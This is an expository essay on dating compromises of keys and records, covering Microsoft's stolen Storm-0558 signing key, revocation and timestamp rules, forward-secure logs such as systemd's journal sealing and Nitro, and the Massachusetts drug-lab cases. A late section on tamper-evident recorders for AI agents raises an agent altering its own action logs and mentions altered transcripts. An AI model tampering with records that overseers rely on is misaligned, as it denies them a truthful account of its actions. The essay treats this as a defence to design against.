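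## Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023, and the rules for old signatures

DigiCert never found out whether the intruder had taken its log's key. In 2023, Microsoft knew that a hacking group had one of its signing keys, because the group was using it, but could not work out when or how the group had got the key. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of federal officials and private-sector security experts.

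### What the key signed

When a user logs in to webmail, an identity server checks the password and issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the token's signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make a working token for any user without knowing a password.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so. The same year, it stopped replacing consumer keys after a major outage linked to the manual replacement process.

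The stolen key should not have worked on the mail of companies and government departments, because Microsoft signed their tokens with different keys. Microsoft's blog post *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In 2018 the company began publishing the details of both kinds of key in one shared list. Its software library for checking tokens confirmed that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When developers connected the mail system to the list in 2022, they wrongly assumed that the library checked both.

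### How the State Department noticed

Microsoft calls the hacking group Storm-0558, and several of the board's sources link it to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 the group used forged tokens to get into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

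The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department paid for a premium license that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to check this log for unusual program behavior. On 16 June 2023 the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

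The stolen key let the group pose as the owner of a mailbox, but the mail system still logged that a program had opened the mail. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later imitated the group's method of extracting email and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. There was no sign that the group could edit the log. A customer with a complete log and no odd entries therefore had fairly good evidence that nobody had used the key on its mailboxes, whereas DigiNotar's clean logs proved very little.

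Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected people's devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key and had not come from its own identity system. The board also writes that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, but does not explain why the key was disabled first.

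### A theft without a date

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. In one, an insider had stolen the key when the company created it, and in another, the group had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Nine months later the company was still investigating. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft lacked the records to determine when or how the key was stolen.

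In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post that appeared to explain how the group Storm-0558 got the key. According to the post, a system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory. A software fault let the key into the snapshot, and someone then moved the file from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's ordinary, internet-connected network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable route, but said it had no logs showing that the group had copied the file, because of its log retention policies.

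In fact, nobody had found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft realized this soon after publishing the post and told the board in November, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft added in the correction that the software fault had affected whether the file could leave the isolated network, not whether the file could contain the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment by mistake and the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

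That is plausible. Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network through that account between April and August 2021, looking for information about identity systems, and this is the group's only other known intrusion there. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions, and the lack of other known break-ins is weak evidence because the company had also failed to notice the theft of the signing key.

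The key could have been stolen at any time after Microsoft created it in 2016. The crash dump story, if true, would rule out a theft before April 2021. Microsoft told the board that the errors in its post were "not material." The board disagreed, because the post had left customers thinking that Microsoft knew how the group got in, when nobody knew whether the weakness was still there.

It is also uncertain when the group began using the key. The earliest known access was on 15 May 2023, but the board heard that the misuse might have started earlier, because Microsoft had based its published date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's report was 17 May, so the earliest known access is close to the limit of what such logs would cover. Microsoft found that the group had set up its servers only days before the first malicious activity, which suggests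 that the campaign was new. However, the company also said that the group had previously used better-hidden networks, so an earlier campaign might not have involved these servers.

If Microsoft's account of the flaw is right, the mail system did not accept consumer keys for organizations' mail until the change in 2022, so the group could not have used the key there any earlier. That date does not limit when the group could have used the key on consumer accounts.

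### What investigators could still search for

DigiCert's log had been using its key until the break-in, so its genuine promises looked just like forged ones. Forged Microsoft tokens were easier to identify because the company's identity system was no longer supposed to sign tokens with the 2016 key. Investigators could treat any recent token signed with that key as forged and search the logs for more.

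Microsoft also obtained the program the group used to sign tokens, and the group's continued attempts to use the disabled key helped show which accounts it had been targeting. The US government used a legal order to the hosting company to get a copy of the disk from a server the group had rented. The copy showed that the group had entered one State Department mailbox beyond the 12 the department already knew about.

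Microsoft believes it identified exactly which people the group targeted, but it could search only the logs it still had. Forged tokens from the years when Microsoft's identity system used the key would also have been much harder to distinguish from genuine ones.

Few if any of the other victims had bought the premium license, so most could not check Microsoft's findings and depended largely on the company that had lost the key to tell them what had happened. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for victims it had identified, but this recorded only new activity, because Microsoft had never collected the earlier data. At the Commerce Department, the company first reported that the group had entered on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later put the first access on 6 June. The British victims also lacked the logs, and the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said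 about earlier activity.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep those logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. It suggested keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. It also wanted customers to receive logs of access to their data at no extra charge, with at least six months of history.

Under the first rule, Microsoft would still have had logs from 2021, because the key was still valid in 2023. But those logs might not have included the theft. If the group copied the key from a stray crash dump, a log of access to the proper key store would not have recorded it, and the recommendation would have helped only if Microsoft had also logged access to the debugging environment.

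Another approach is to keep a list of every token issued. According to the board, Google relies as far as possible on credentials it records in a database when it issues them. A forged credential fails even if its signature is valid, because it is not in the database. This works even if no one knows when the key was stolen, as long as the thief cannot add entries to the database.

### Revocation and invalidity dates

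Login tokens are needed only for a short time, so disabling a token-signing key does little harm to honest users. A signed contract, however, may have to remain valid for decades. If the signer's key is stolen during that time, a verifier needs a way to decide which of the old signatures to accept.

The certificate authority that vouched for the key can revoke its certificate by adding it to a public revocation list. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard also known as RFC 5280, allows each entry on the list to carry two dates. The revocation date is when the authority processed the revocation. The optional invalidity date is when the key is known or suspected to have been compromised. If a key's owner discovers on 5 April that a thief may have had it since 10 March, and the authority revokes the certificate that day, the entry should give 5 April as the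 revocation date and 10 March as the invalidity date.

The standard advises against setting the revocation date earlier than revocation lists the authority has already published. Somebody who checked the certificate on 20 March would have found nothing wrong, and a revocation date of 5 April is consistent with that result.

Many programs may never use the second date, because the standard's basic procedure checks whether a certificate is valid now, and support for checking it at a past date is optional. From 5 April onward, a program that does only the minimum will reject every signature made with the key, including genuine ones from the year before.

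Mozilla departs from the standard for website certificates. Under its policy, authorities should move the revocation date itself back if they learn the key was compromised earlier, because some programs treat that date as the start of the compromise.

Authorities can also backdate revocations for signed software. Windows, for example, can still accept a program after its maker's certificate has been revoked, if a timestamp shows that it was signed before the revocation date. Suppose a thief signs malware on 20 March and gets a genuine timestamp for it. If the revocation date is 5 April, Windows still accepts the malware. Moving the date back to 10 March blocks it, along with anything the real maker released after that day. An even earlier date would be safer if the time of the theft is in doubt, but it would block more legitimate software.

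The invalidity date also depends heavily on the owner's account of the theft, which may be mistaken or dishonest. An owner who regrets a contract could claim that a thief took the key the day before the signing. The date the authority processed the revocation is harder to manipulate, which is a reason to use it even though it is usually too late.

### Timestamps and proof of existence

A timestamp from a separate authority lets a verifier accept an old signature after the certificate has been revoked. In RFC 3161, the timestamping protocol described earlier, Adams and colleagues suggest obtaining the timestamp within minutes or hours of signing. The verifier later checks that:

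1. the timestamp is genuine and belongs to this signature;
2. its date falls within the certificate's period of validity;
3. its date is earlier than the revocation date, if the certificate has been revoked.

Pinkas, who co-wrote the protocol, sets out the same conditions in a related specification. Instead of a timestamp, that specification also allows a "time mark", which is an entry in a secure audit trail kept by a trusted third party.

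The third check uses the revocation date, but the signature is safe from the thief only if the timestamp is earlier than the theft. For a signature that is certainly genuine, the order of events is:

signing ≤ timestamp < theft ≤ revocation

The procedure confirms only that the timestamp came before the revocation, so anything the thief signs and timestamps between the theft and the revocation will pass. If Storm-0558 had forged contracts in May 2023 and had them timestamped at once, every one would have passed, because Microsoft did not disable the key until June.

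Adams and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A policy can give signers a fixed period in which to report a stolen key, and a verifier may have to wait until that period ends before relying on a signature. This helps when the owner discovers a theft quickly, but it would have done little for Microsoft if the group had already had the key for two years.

The European standards body ETSI bases its rules on proof of existence, which is evidence that a particular object existed at a particular time. Its current standard is EN 319 102-1, *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2024), which the European Union refers to in a 2025 regulation on services that validate electronic signatures. If a certificate has been revoked, the verifier looks for the earliest proof that the signature existed. If that proof predates the revocation, the signature can still be valid. If no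 proof predates the revocation, the result is "indeterminate," because the signature could be genuine or forged.

In its replies to comments on a draft, ETSI (2015) explained that a timestamp on a signature proves the existence of the signature value only, not of the certificate or its revocation status. Someone checking a contract in 2040 may therefore also need dated copies of the certificate and the revocation information from the time of signing.

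A timestamping authority may also have to revoke its own certificate. If it is retiring a key that is still safe and states the reason, Adams and colleagues treat its earlier timestamps as valid. If it gives no reason, verifiers must reject every timestamp signed with that key. If the key was stolen, its timestamps need to be confirmed by the authority's audit trail or by a second authority.

The second authority can become involved later, as long as it acts before the theft. Suppose it timestamps the first authority's token in 2025, and a thief takes the first authority's key in 2026. The second timestamp shows that the token already existed in 2025, so the thief cannot have made it. Likewise, an outsider's old copy of a signed tree head shows that the entries it covers were in a certificate log before the theft. Adams and colleagues recommend renewing timestamps this way even if no key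 is stolen, because every key has a limited life.

### Three documents and one stolen key

Suppose the director of a company signs a contract on 1 March and has it timestamped on 2 March. A thief copies the director's key at an unknown time after 10 March, and the certificate is revoked on 5 April. In May, a supplier presents a guarantee dated 3 March, with a valid signature from the same key but no timestamp.

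The contract can still be trusted because it existed by 2 March, and the thief did not have the key until after 10 March. The timestamp does not prove that the director signed on exactly 1 March, but this rarely matters.

The guarantee also bears a date before the theft, but whoever signed it chose that date. The earliest evidence that it existed is from May, so the thief could have made it at any time after getting the key, even after the revocation. Under ETSI's test, the result is indeterminate. The guarantee may still be genuine, since many honest people never use timestamps. The supplier might still be able to validate it with a record from elsewhere, such as an email provider's copy of the same file received on 4 March.

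A third document, a purchase order timestamped 20 March, shows the weakness in the usual test. The order passes because its timestamp is before the revocation, but the thief may already have had the key by then. A 30-day reporting period would help. The contract's period ends on 1 April, before the revocation, but the order's period runs until 19 April, so a careful verifier would still be waiting when the revocation appeared.

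| Document | Earliest proof of existence | Compared with the revocation on 5 April | If the theft came after 10 March | If the earliest theft date is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract dated 1 March | 2 March | Passes | Not the thief's work | Could be the thief's work |
| Guarantee dated 3 March | May | Indeterminate | Could be the thief's work | Could be the thief's work |
| Purchase order | 20 March | Passes | Could be the thief's work | Could be the thief's work |

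The last column is closer to Microsoft's position. The company in the example can rule out a theft before 10 March only if it has evidence, such as proof that the key was locked in a vault until then. Without such evidence, the timestamp still shows that the contract existed by 2 March, but no longer shows who signed it. The contract still passes the formal test, because that test doesn't use the date of the theft.

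Even then, there is more reason to believe the contract than the guarantee. A thief could have forged the guarantee with a key taken at any time before it appeared in May, but to forge the contract they would have needed the key by 2 March and then had to escape notice for nearly five weeks. And if the dispute over the contract began only in late March, few people would have had a reason to forge it at the beginning of the month. A verifier would have to weigh such facts case by case, which no signature-checking program does.

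A key can't be stolen before it exists, so its creation date is the earliest possible date of the theft. Microsoft's key was seven years old, so this did little to narrow down when it was stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month, mainly to limit how long a stolen key remains useful. Frequent replacement also protects old signatures. If the director had switched to a new key on 1 March and destroyed the previous one, a thief who broke in later could not have forged anything under February's key. In some logs, keys are replaced and destroyed at much shorter intervals.

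## Logs designed so that a later break-in cannot rewrite earlier entries

A logger can achieve forward security by replacing its key every few minutes, or even after every entry, and destroying the old one, so that an intruder finds only the current key. Bellare and Yee set out this idea in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. Schneier and Kelsey published a complete design in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), followed by a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They intended it for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that a bank inspects from time to time.

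### How the key changes

The logging machine and the trusted computer start with the same secret key, K(0). After each entry, the logger replaces its key with a hash of that key:

K(i + 1) = H(K(i))

Anyone who has K(5) can compute every later key but cannot work backward to K(4), because a hash is practically impossible to reverse. The logger must also erase every copy of K(4) from the machine, or the scheme fails.

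The logger uses each key to compute a message authentication code, or tag, for one entry. A tag is like a signature, except that the same secret key makes and checks it. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logger computes the tag on entry *i* from K(i) and the latest value of a hash chain, so the tag covers that entry and all the entries before it. The logger also encrypts each entry with a key derived from K(i), which prevents an intruder from reading the old entries.

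To check the log, the trusted computer obtains a copy, works out the keys from K(0), recomputes the hash chain and compares the last tag with its own result. If they match, all the entries in the copy pass the check.

An intruder who takes over after entry 100 can edit entry 60 and recompute the hash chain, but they need K(60) to make a matching tag, and the only key left on the machine is K(101). The trusted computer will detect the mismatch. But from entry 101 onward, the intruder has the right keys and can write anything, and the log will still pass verification.

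With these logs, nobody can change an entry made before the break-in without causing the check to fail, but entries made afterward may be false. The check does not show when the break-in happened, though the log may help establish this, because the protected entries sometimes include the intruder's first steps.

The intruder can also delete the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only reveal a deletion, and that preventing one takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They acknowledge that their method is unnecessary if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer, since it can send each entry there immediately.

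The trusted computer knows K(0), so whoever controls it could forge the entire log. This is acceptable when a company checks its own machines, but less so when it wants to convince a customer or a court. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography so that someone could check a log without being able to create one.

### Cutting off the end

Deleting entries from the middle of a log breaks the hash chain, but deleting them from the end does not. If an intruder deletes entries 61 to 100 of a 100-entry log, the remaining chain is consistent and the tag on entry 60 is genuine, so the log looks exactly like that of a machine on which nothing happened after entry 60. The deleted entries may well be the ones that showed how the intruder got in.

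With Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the intruder can't resume logging after the cut because the next entry would need K(61), so the log has to end there. That looks suspicious if the machine was obviously running for another week, but a crash or a full disk could also have ended the log.

Schneier and Kelsey guard against truncation partly by having the logger write a closing entry and erase its key when it finishes a log. An intruder who arrives later cannot make a valid closing entry at an earlier point. The trusted computer also confirms the start of each log, so nobody can delete the file and credibly claim that it never existed. But a log still in use has no closing entry, so a verifier needs an anchor to tell whether it is complete.

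### A break-in at 14:07

Most Linux systems include systemd, a suite of programs that starts and supervises other software. Its log, the journal, has had an optional sealing feature since 2012. The administrator generates the keys and stores the verification key on a different machine. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues explain how the feature works and what was wrong with it.

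The journal changes its key once per period, by default every 15 minutes. It computes a tag, called a seal, over the period's entries, then moves to the next key and erases the old one. Each key belongs to a fixed stretch of clock time, so a verifier knows which key should have sealed an entry from 13:50.

At 96 periods a day, a log goes through 35,040 keys in a year. With a plain hash, a verifier would have to compute every key in sequence to reach the last. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) notes this drawback in the original scheme. The journal instead uses a method from *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013), which gives the verifier a secret shortcut to any period's key. The logging machine doesn't need the shortcut and shouldn't have it, because an intruder who found the verification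 key there could compute all the old keys.

Suppose an intruder gains full control of the machine at 14:07.

| Entry written at | Period of its key | Position after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | 13:15–13:30 | Protected, because the key no longer exists |
| 13:52 | 13:45–14:00 | Protected, if the software had sealed the period by 14:07 |
| 14:03 | 14:00–14:15 | Honestly written, but the intruder has the key and can change it |
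| 14:10 | 14:00–14:15 | May be false |
| 14:40 | 14:30–14:45 | May be false, because the intruder can compute this key from the stolen one |

According to Dörre and Ottenhues, the software seals a period only when an entry from a later period arrives. The protection of the 13:52 entry therefore depends on some program having logged something between 14:00 and 14:07. Otherwise, the old key may still have been on the machine. A busy server is unlikely to go those seven minutes without a log entry.

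A bigger weakness is that the intruder can rewrite entries from the seven minutes before the break-in. Those entries were genuine when the software wrote them, and they may include the intruder's attempts to get in. Shorter periods would expose fewer of them.

The table also applies only if the investigator knows that the break-in happened at 14:07. If the evidence shows only that it happened sometime between 11:20 and 14:07, the investigator can rely on the seals only for entries before 11:15. The seals on entries from 13:00 will pass verification whether the break-in came before or after 13:00.

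### A sound method with incomplete checks

Dörre and Ottenhues reported three flaws to the systemd developers in January 2023 and published them that June in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. All three had existed since 2012.

The most serious flaw was in the verification program, which rejected keys that were too old for the entries they had sealed but accepted keys that were too new. An intruder could therefore change entries from long before the break-in, and the program would not report a problem.

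Another flaw let an intruder cut off the end of a log and then resume logging. The journal added no seal for a period without entries, so the verification program could not distinguish a quiet period from one whose entries the intruder had removed. The remaining flaw affected filtered views, such as a list of entries from one service. The program did not fully check the indexes behind these views, so an intruder could hide entries that were still in the file.

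The errors came from how the software used the cryptography, which was sound. Dörre and Ottenhues proved that with the missing checks in place, an intruder could change the protected entries only by breaking the underlying tags. The developers accepted patches for the two more serious flaws and released them in systemd 255 in December 2023. The patch against cutting off the end of the log is weaker than the one the researchers proposed. If the log service stopped during the last full period before the break-in, an intruder can still remove that period's later entries unnoticed. The patch for filtered views was not among those accepted.

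NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the entry for the filtered-view flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, is labelled "Disputed" because the developers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability. SUSE, a company that distributes Linux, rated the flaw in detecting shortened logs 2.3 out of 10 for severity, compared with the database's 5.3. SUSE's score assumes an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine. Sealing is meant to protect the log from such an attacker, so that assumption is a weaker reason for a low score here than it is for most flaws.

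An investigator can recheck an old sealed log with a newer version of the program. This should expose entries that somebody sealed with too new a key, because the patch for that flaw changed only how the program checks logs. It will not help much with missing entries, since the older software never wrote seals for periods when nothing was logged.

### Recovering the undamaged part of a log

Using a new key for each entry would protect more of what was logged in the minutes before a break-in, but it takes more computing. It also works only if the logger tags each entry immediately, because an intruder may be able to change entries that are waiting in a queue.

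Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues designed a logger called Nitro to address both problems (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It runs inside that core, tags each record immediately and then replaces the key. The team assumes that an intruder needs at least a brief moment to get from the first steps of an attack to full control, and by then Nitro has erased the keys for the records of those steps.

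Nitro combines the tags of successive records into one running tag, which it keeps in memory. To pass off a shortened log as complete, an intruder would need the running tag from the point of the cut, which Nitro has overwritten. Some earlier loggers stored their old tags unencrypted next to the log, where an intruder could pick out the right one. Nitro also stores a tag from time to time, but encrypts it with a key that it then erases.

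The stored tags also help salvage a damaged log. With only one tag for the whole log, a single changed record makes the check fail, and the auditor can't tell which records are still good. Suppose instead that Nitro has stored a tag after every 1,000 records, and an intruder changes record 3,400. The auditor recomputes the encrypted tags and finds that those for records 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 match, but the one for record 4,000 doesn't. The first 3,000 records are therefore unaltered, provided the logger wrote them before the break-in. Records 3,001 to 3,399 are unaltered too, but the auditor can't prove it from the stored tags.

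Zhao and colleagues tested this by running two simulated attacks 20 times each, with a tag stored after every record. Nitro detected the tampering in every run and correctly identified the unmodified records. Their proof implies this result, so the runs mainly tested whether the program matches the proof. The journal's history shows that this is worth testing, though 40 runs of two attacks might not reveal a missing check.

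The Nitro paper acknowledges that recovery works only if a copy of the records survives, and that an intruder with full control could erase everything on the disk. It therefore suggests combining Nitro with storage that nobody can overwrite, so that the intruder can damage only the most recent records.

Records can also go missing because the logger is overloaded. QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost 31% to 98% of its records in seven stress tests, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. Zhao and colleagues also report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better in ordinary use. An investigator who finds a gap in a busy server's log should therefore consider overload as well as tampering.

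### How often to anchor

An anchor reveals when a log has been shortened, without relying on erased keys. Yağız and colleagues recommend anchoring the root of a Merkle tree together with the number of entries. Whoever holds the anchor must be independent of the operator. The software described in *BioFirewall* can send its latest hash to an outside store, but the release does not include such a store, and the same administrators control both the log and the program that checks it.

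Anchors protect only the entries they cover. Anything logged since the last anchor is exposed, unless the logger also uses changing keys. The exposed period can be as long as the interval between anchors:

longest exposed period = entries per anchor × average time between entries

*Agent Flight Recorder* applies this to AI agents. The system makes a structured record of each action an agent takes through its tools, including what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved and what happened. It groups the records into batches, builds a Merkle tree from each and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's anchor, so that a missing batch can be detected. It then posts the result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and that no single party can easily rewrite. The records themselves stay with the operator.

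The researchers calculated the costs for 100,000 records at one record per second. They used processing costs measured on a test network and assumed prices for the main Ethereum blockchain and a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Records per anchor | Longest exposed period | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on the main chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
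| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | $0.23 | $689 |

Suppose the operator posted an anchor at exactly 14:00, before the 14:07 break-in. With 1,000 records per anchor, the next anchor is not due until 14:16:40, so seven minutes of records are exposed. With 100 per anchor, the latest anchor dates from 14:06:40, so only 20 seconds of records are exposed.

Real agents do not work at such a steady pace. An agent that takes three actions an hour would need more than 33 hours to fill a batch of 100. An operator could avoid this delay by also anchoring at fixed times, even when a batch is not full. A blockchain outage also extends the exposed period, and a dishonest operator might delay an anchor deliberately, so somebody has to check that anchors arrive on time.

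The researchers also tested their design by tampering with a log of 10,000 made-up records at ten different positions. A plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last record, because no later record contained its hash. Adding the Merkle trees exposed the changes at all ten positions. Only the anchors revealed a second, internally consistent version of the log, which an operator might show to a different customer. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers note that detecting that the end of a log was cut off after a break-in still requires a copy of the records elsewhere.

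*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a blockchain mainly for disputes between organizations that have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. If they have, a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler. For a company's internal audits, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. In every case, the anchor shows that the records existed but cannot restore them if the operator loses them.

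Anchors and changing keys work well together. Anchors reveal when the end of a log is missing and can convince outsiders that the log is unaltered, while changing keys protect entries made since the last anchor from undetected edits. The combination could be useful for AI agents because the intruder may be the agent itself, which matters for the altered transcripts of July 2026 discussed later. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agent programs and found that all of them controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed input. Somebody who takes over such a program can probably read a recorder's key stored inside it. With changing keys, they would get only the current one.

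### False entries from before the break-in

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. Dörre and Ottenhues's definition of security even allows the attacker to choose every message in the log before the break-in. It requires only that the attacker cannot change those messages afterward.

A log can also be incomplete from the start. *Agent Flight Recorder* records only the actions that pass through its gateway, so an action that takes another route leaves no record for an anchor to protect. The researchers suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, which would make the gateway harder to bypass. They have not built this and do not expect it to guarantee a complete log.

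## The Massachusetts drug laboratories: who must prove that a record is false

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones, including a chemist's signature for a test she never ran. The Massachusetts courts faced this problem after the misconduct of two state chemists, Annie Dookhan and Sonja Farak, came to light. The overseers themselves were unreliable, even though nobody had broken into their laboratories or stolen a key. Thousands of people had criminal records based on the chemists' work.

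### Dookhan's certificates

To convict someone of a drug offense, prosecutors must prove that the substance was an illegal drug. Massachusetts police sent samples to a state laboratory, which returned a drug certificate, a notarized statement of what each sample contained. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014) how the Hinton laboratory in Boston, where Dookhan worked from 2003, produced these certificates. Two chemists signed each one. The primary chemist was responsible for the whole sample and ran quick tests, such as watching for a color change, which left no machine-made record. The primary chemist also prepared a small portion for the secondary chemist, who ran it through an instrument that identifies chemicals and stores its results.

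The second test was a weaker check than it looks, because the secondary chemist tested whatever the primary chemist handed over. If the two results disagreed, the primary chemist typically got the portion back and prepared another. The laboratory usually reported only the final result, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016).

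In June 2011 a supervisor discovered that about ninety samples had left the evidence locker without authorization. Dookhan had taken them and forged an evidence officer's initials in the log book. Linda Han, a senior official responsible for the laboratory, wrote to the local prosecutor that all ninety came from one county and that there was no evidence that the results were affected. The health department's inquiry looked only at those samples. The state police took over the laboratory in July 2012 and investigated more widely, and Dookhan confessed on 28 August.

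For two to three years before she stopped testing in 2011, Annie Dookhan grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them and reported results for all, a practice known as dry labbing. She also contaminated samples on purpose, and at least a few times turned a negative result into a positive one. As secondary chemist, she falsified reports that the instrument was working properly. She handled samples in more than 40,000 cases. In November 2013 she pleaded guilty to 27 charges, and the court sentenced her to three to five years in prison.

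Annie Dookhan's certificates looked the same whether or not she had run the test. She was usually the only witness to what she had done, and she told investigators that she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly. She seems to have wanted to look productive rather than to harm particular defendants, so she had little reason to remember individual cases.

According to her confession, Dookhan began dry labbing in 2008 or 2009. But she had been reporting far more results than any colleague since 2004, and the word of someone who falsified records for years is a poor basis for a start date. The court's later rule covered every certificate she had signed as a chemist, whatever its date. The court did not extend the rule to other chemists' certificates because the state police investigation and the laboratory's internal inquiry had found no sign that her misconduct affected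 their cases. The Inspector General's office reached a similar conclusion in a separate 15-month review, published the day before the court ruled. In *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014), the office announced that no other chemist had intentionally falsified results and that Dookhan had not tampered with her colleagues' results.

### What Scott still had to prove

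In April 2011 police arrested Rakim Scott and found him trying to hide five bags of what looked like crack cocaine. Dookhan signed the drug analysis certificate. That September, before her misconduct was public, Scott admitted to facts sufficient for a guilty finding. He later asked to withdraw the admission, a request that Massachusetts courts treat like one to withdraw a guilty plea.

Under the court's two-part test, a defendant must show that serious government misconduct occurred in their own case before the plea, and that there is a reasonable probability they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about it. Prosecutors argued that Scott had shown neither.

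On the first part, the Supreme Judicial Court recognized that the defendant might never be able to prove what Dookhan had done with his sample. It therefore created a conclusive presumption, which the other side may not rebut. A defendant satisfied the first part by producing a certificate that Dookhan had signed as a chemist. Her signature as a notary, certifying other people's signatures, was not enough. The Inspector General's report called for treating as suspect every sample she had handled as primary chemist. The court's presumption also covered her secondary tests, partly because the certificates did not clearly show which role she had played.

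The court presumed misconduct but did not presume that Scott's bags contained something other than cocaine. Scott still had to prove that the misconduct affected his decision to plead guilty, because the court reasoned that defendants can get evidence about their own decisions. A judge could consider the other evidence of drugs, the terms of the plea deal and matters such as the risk of deportation. However, the judge could not consider a claim by prosecutors that they would have offered to retest the drugs, since this would base one hypothetical on another.

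Scott had not submitted a statement that he would have acted differently. The court set aside an order in his favor and sent the case back, so its best-known ruling on Dookhan did not itself overturn a conviction.

This divided the burden sensibly, because each side had to prove only what it could reasonably find out. But every defendant still needed to know about the misconduct, find a lawyer and file a motion. The court later extended the presumption to people convicted at trial, but not to those who had pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed their certificates. It also ruled in 2015 that anyone who won a new trial could not receive a harsher sentence than before, which removed a strong reason not to seek a new trial.

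### Letters to 20,000 people

By May 2016 prosecutors had listed more than 20,000 people with convictions or similar outcomes in over 24,000 cases. That September they mailed about 21,000 letters, and the post office returned 5,767. By late October, defendants had filed just 20 motions, and prosecutors in Suffolk County had moved to drop another 175 cases.

In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the prosecutors argued that the existing process worked and that many people who received the letter did not want to revisit that part of their lives. The court was skeptical. Even after someone has served their time, a drug conviction can lead to deportation, keep them out of public housing and many jobs, and lengthen a later sentence. The letter was also a poor test of interest, because it came in an envelope with the name of a Philadelphia claims company on it and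 did not explain the presumption or the right to a lawyer. The Spanish version translated "vacated" with a word that means moving out of a building.

### Case by case or all at once

Three convicted people and the Committee for Public Counsel Services, the state's public defender agency, asked the court to throw out all the convictions. They argued that the state had too few lawyers to handle thousands of separate motions, so individual review would not happen in practice. They preferred dismissal with prejudice, which bars prosecutors from bringing the charge again. Their alternative was dismissal without prejudice, with a year for prosecutors to retry the cases.

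The prosecutors replied that mass dismissal would abandon the balance the court had struck in *Scott*. They added that reopening cases without the defendants' consent would be unfair, because people who had not asked for a new trial could face one and could be arrested if they failed to appear.

The Supreme Judicial Court accepted parts of both arguments. It agreed that the shortage of lawyers was a real danger and that some defendants might not want a new trial. But it regarded dismissal with prejudice as a last resort, for cases where a fair trial was no longer possible or the misconduct called for a stronger deterrent. Prosecutors could still retest the drugs or use other evidence, and the court had seen no evidence that they had done anything wrong. It also worried that dismissing the remaining cases would be unfair to defendants who had already won new trials and been convicted again.

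Justice Geraldine Hines dissented, arguing that the court was relying on prosecutors to dismiss cases they had always been free to dismiss, and that defendants had already waited more than four years. She saw little danger to the public in vacating the convictions, because about 62% of the cases involved possession alone and most defendants had probably finished their sentences. Justice Barbara Lenk, who voted with the majority, pointed out that the state had dealt with fewer than 2,000 cases in five years. In *Bridgeman, et al. v. District Attorney*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers wanted the court to presume that the fraud had harmed every defendant, which would have removed the part of the test that *Scott* had left defendants to prove.

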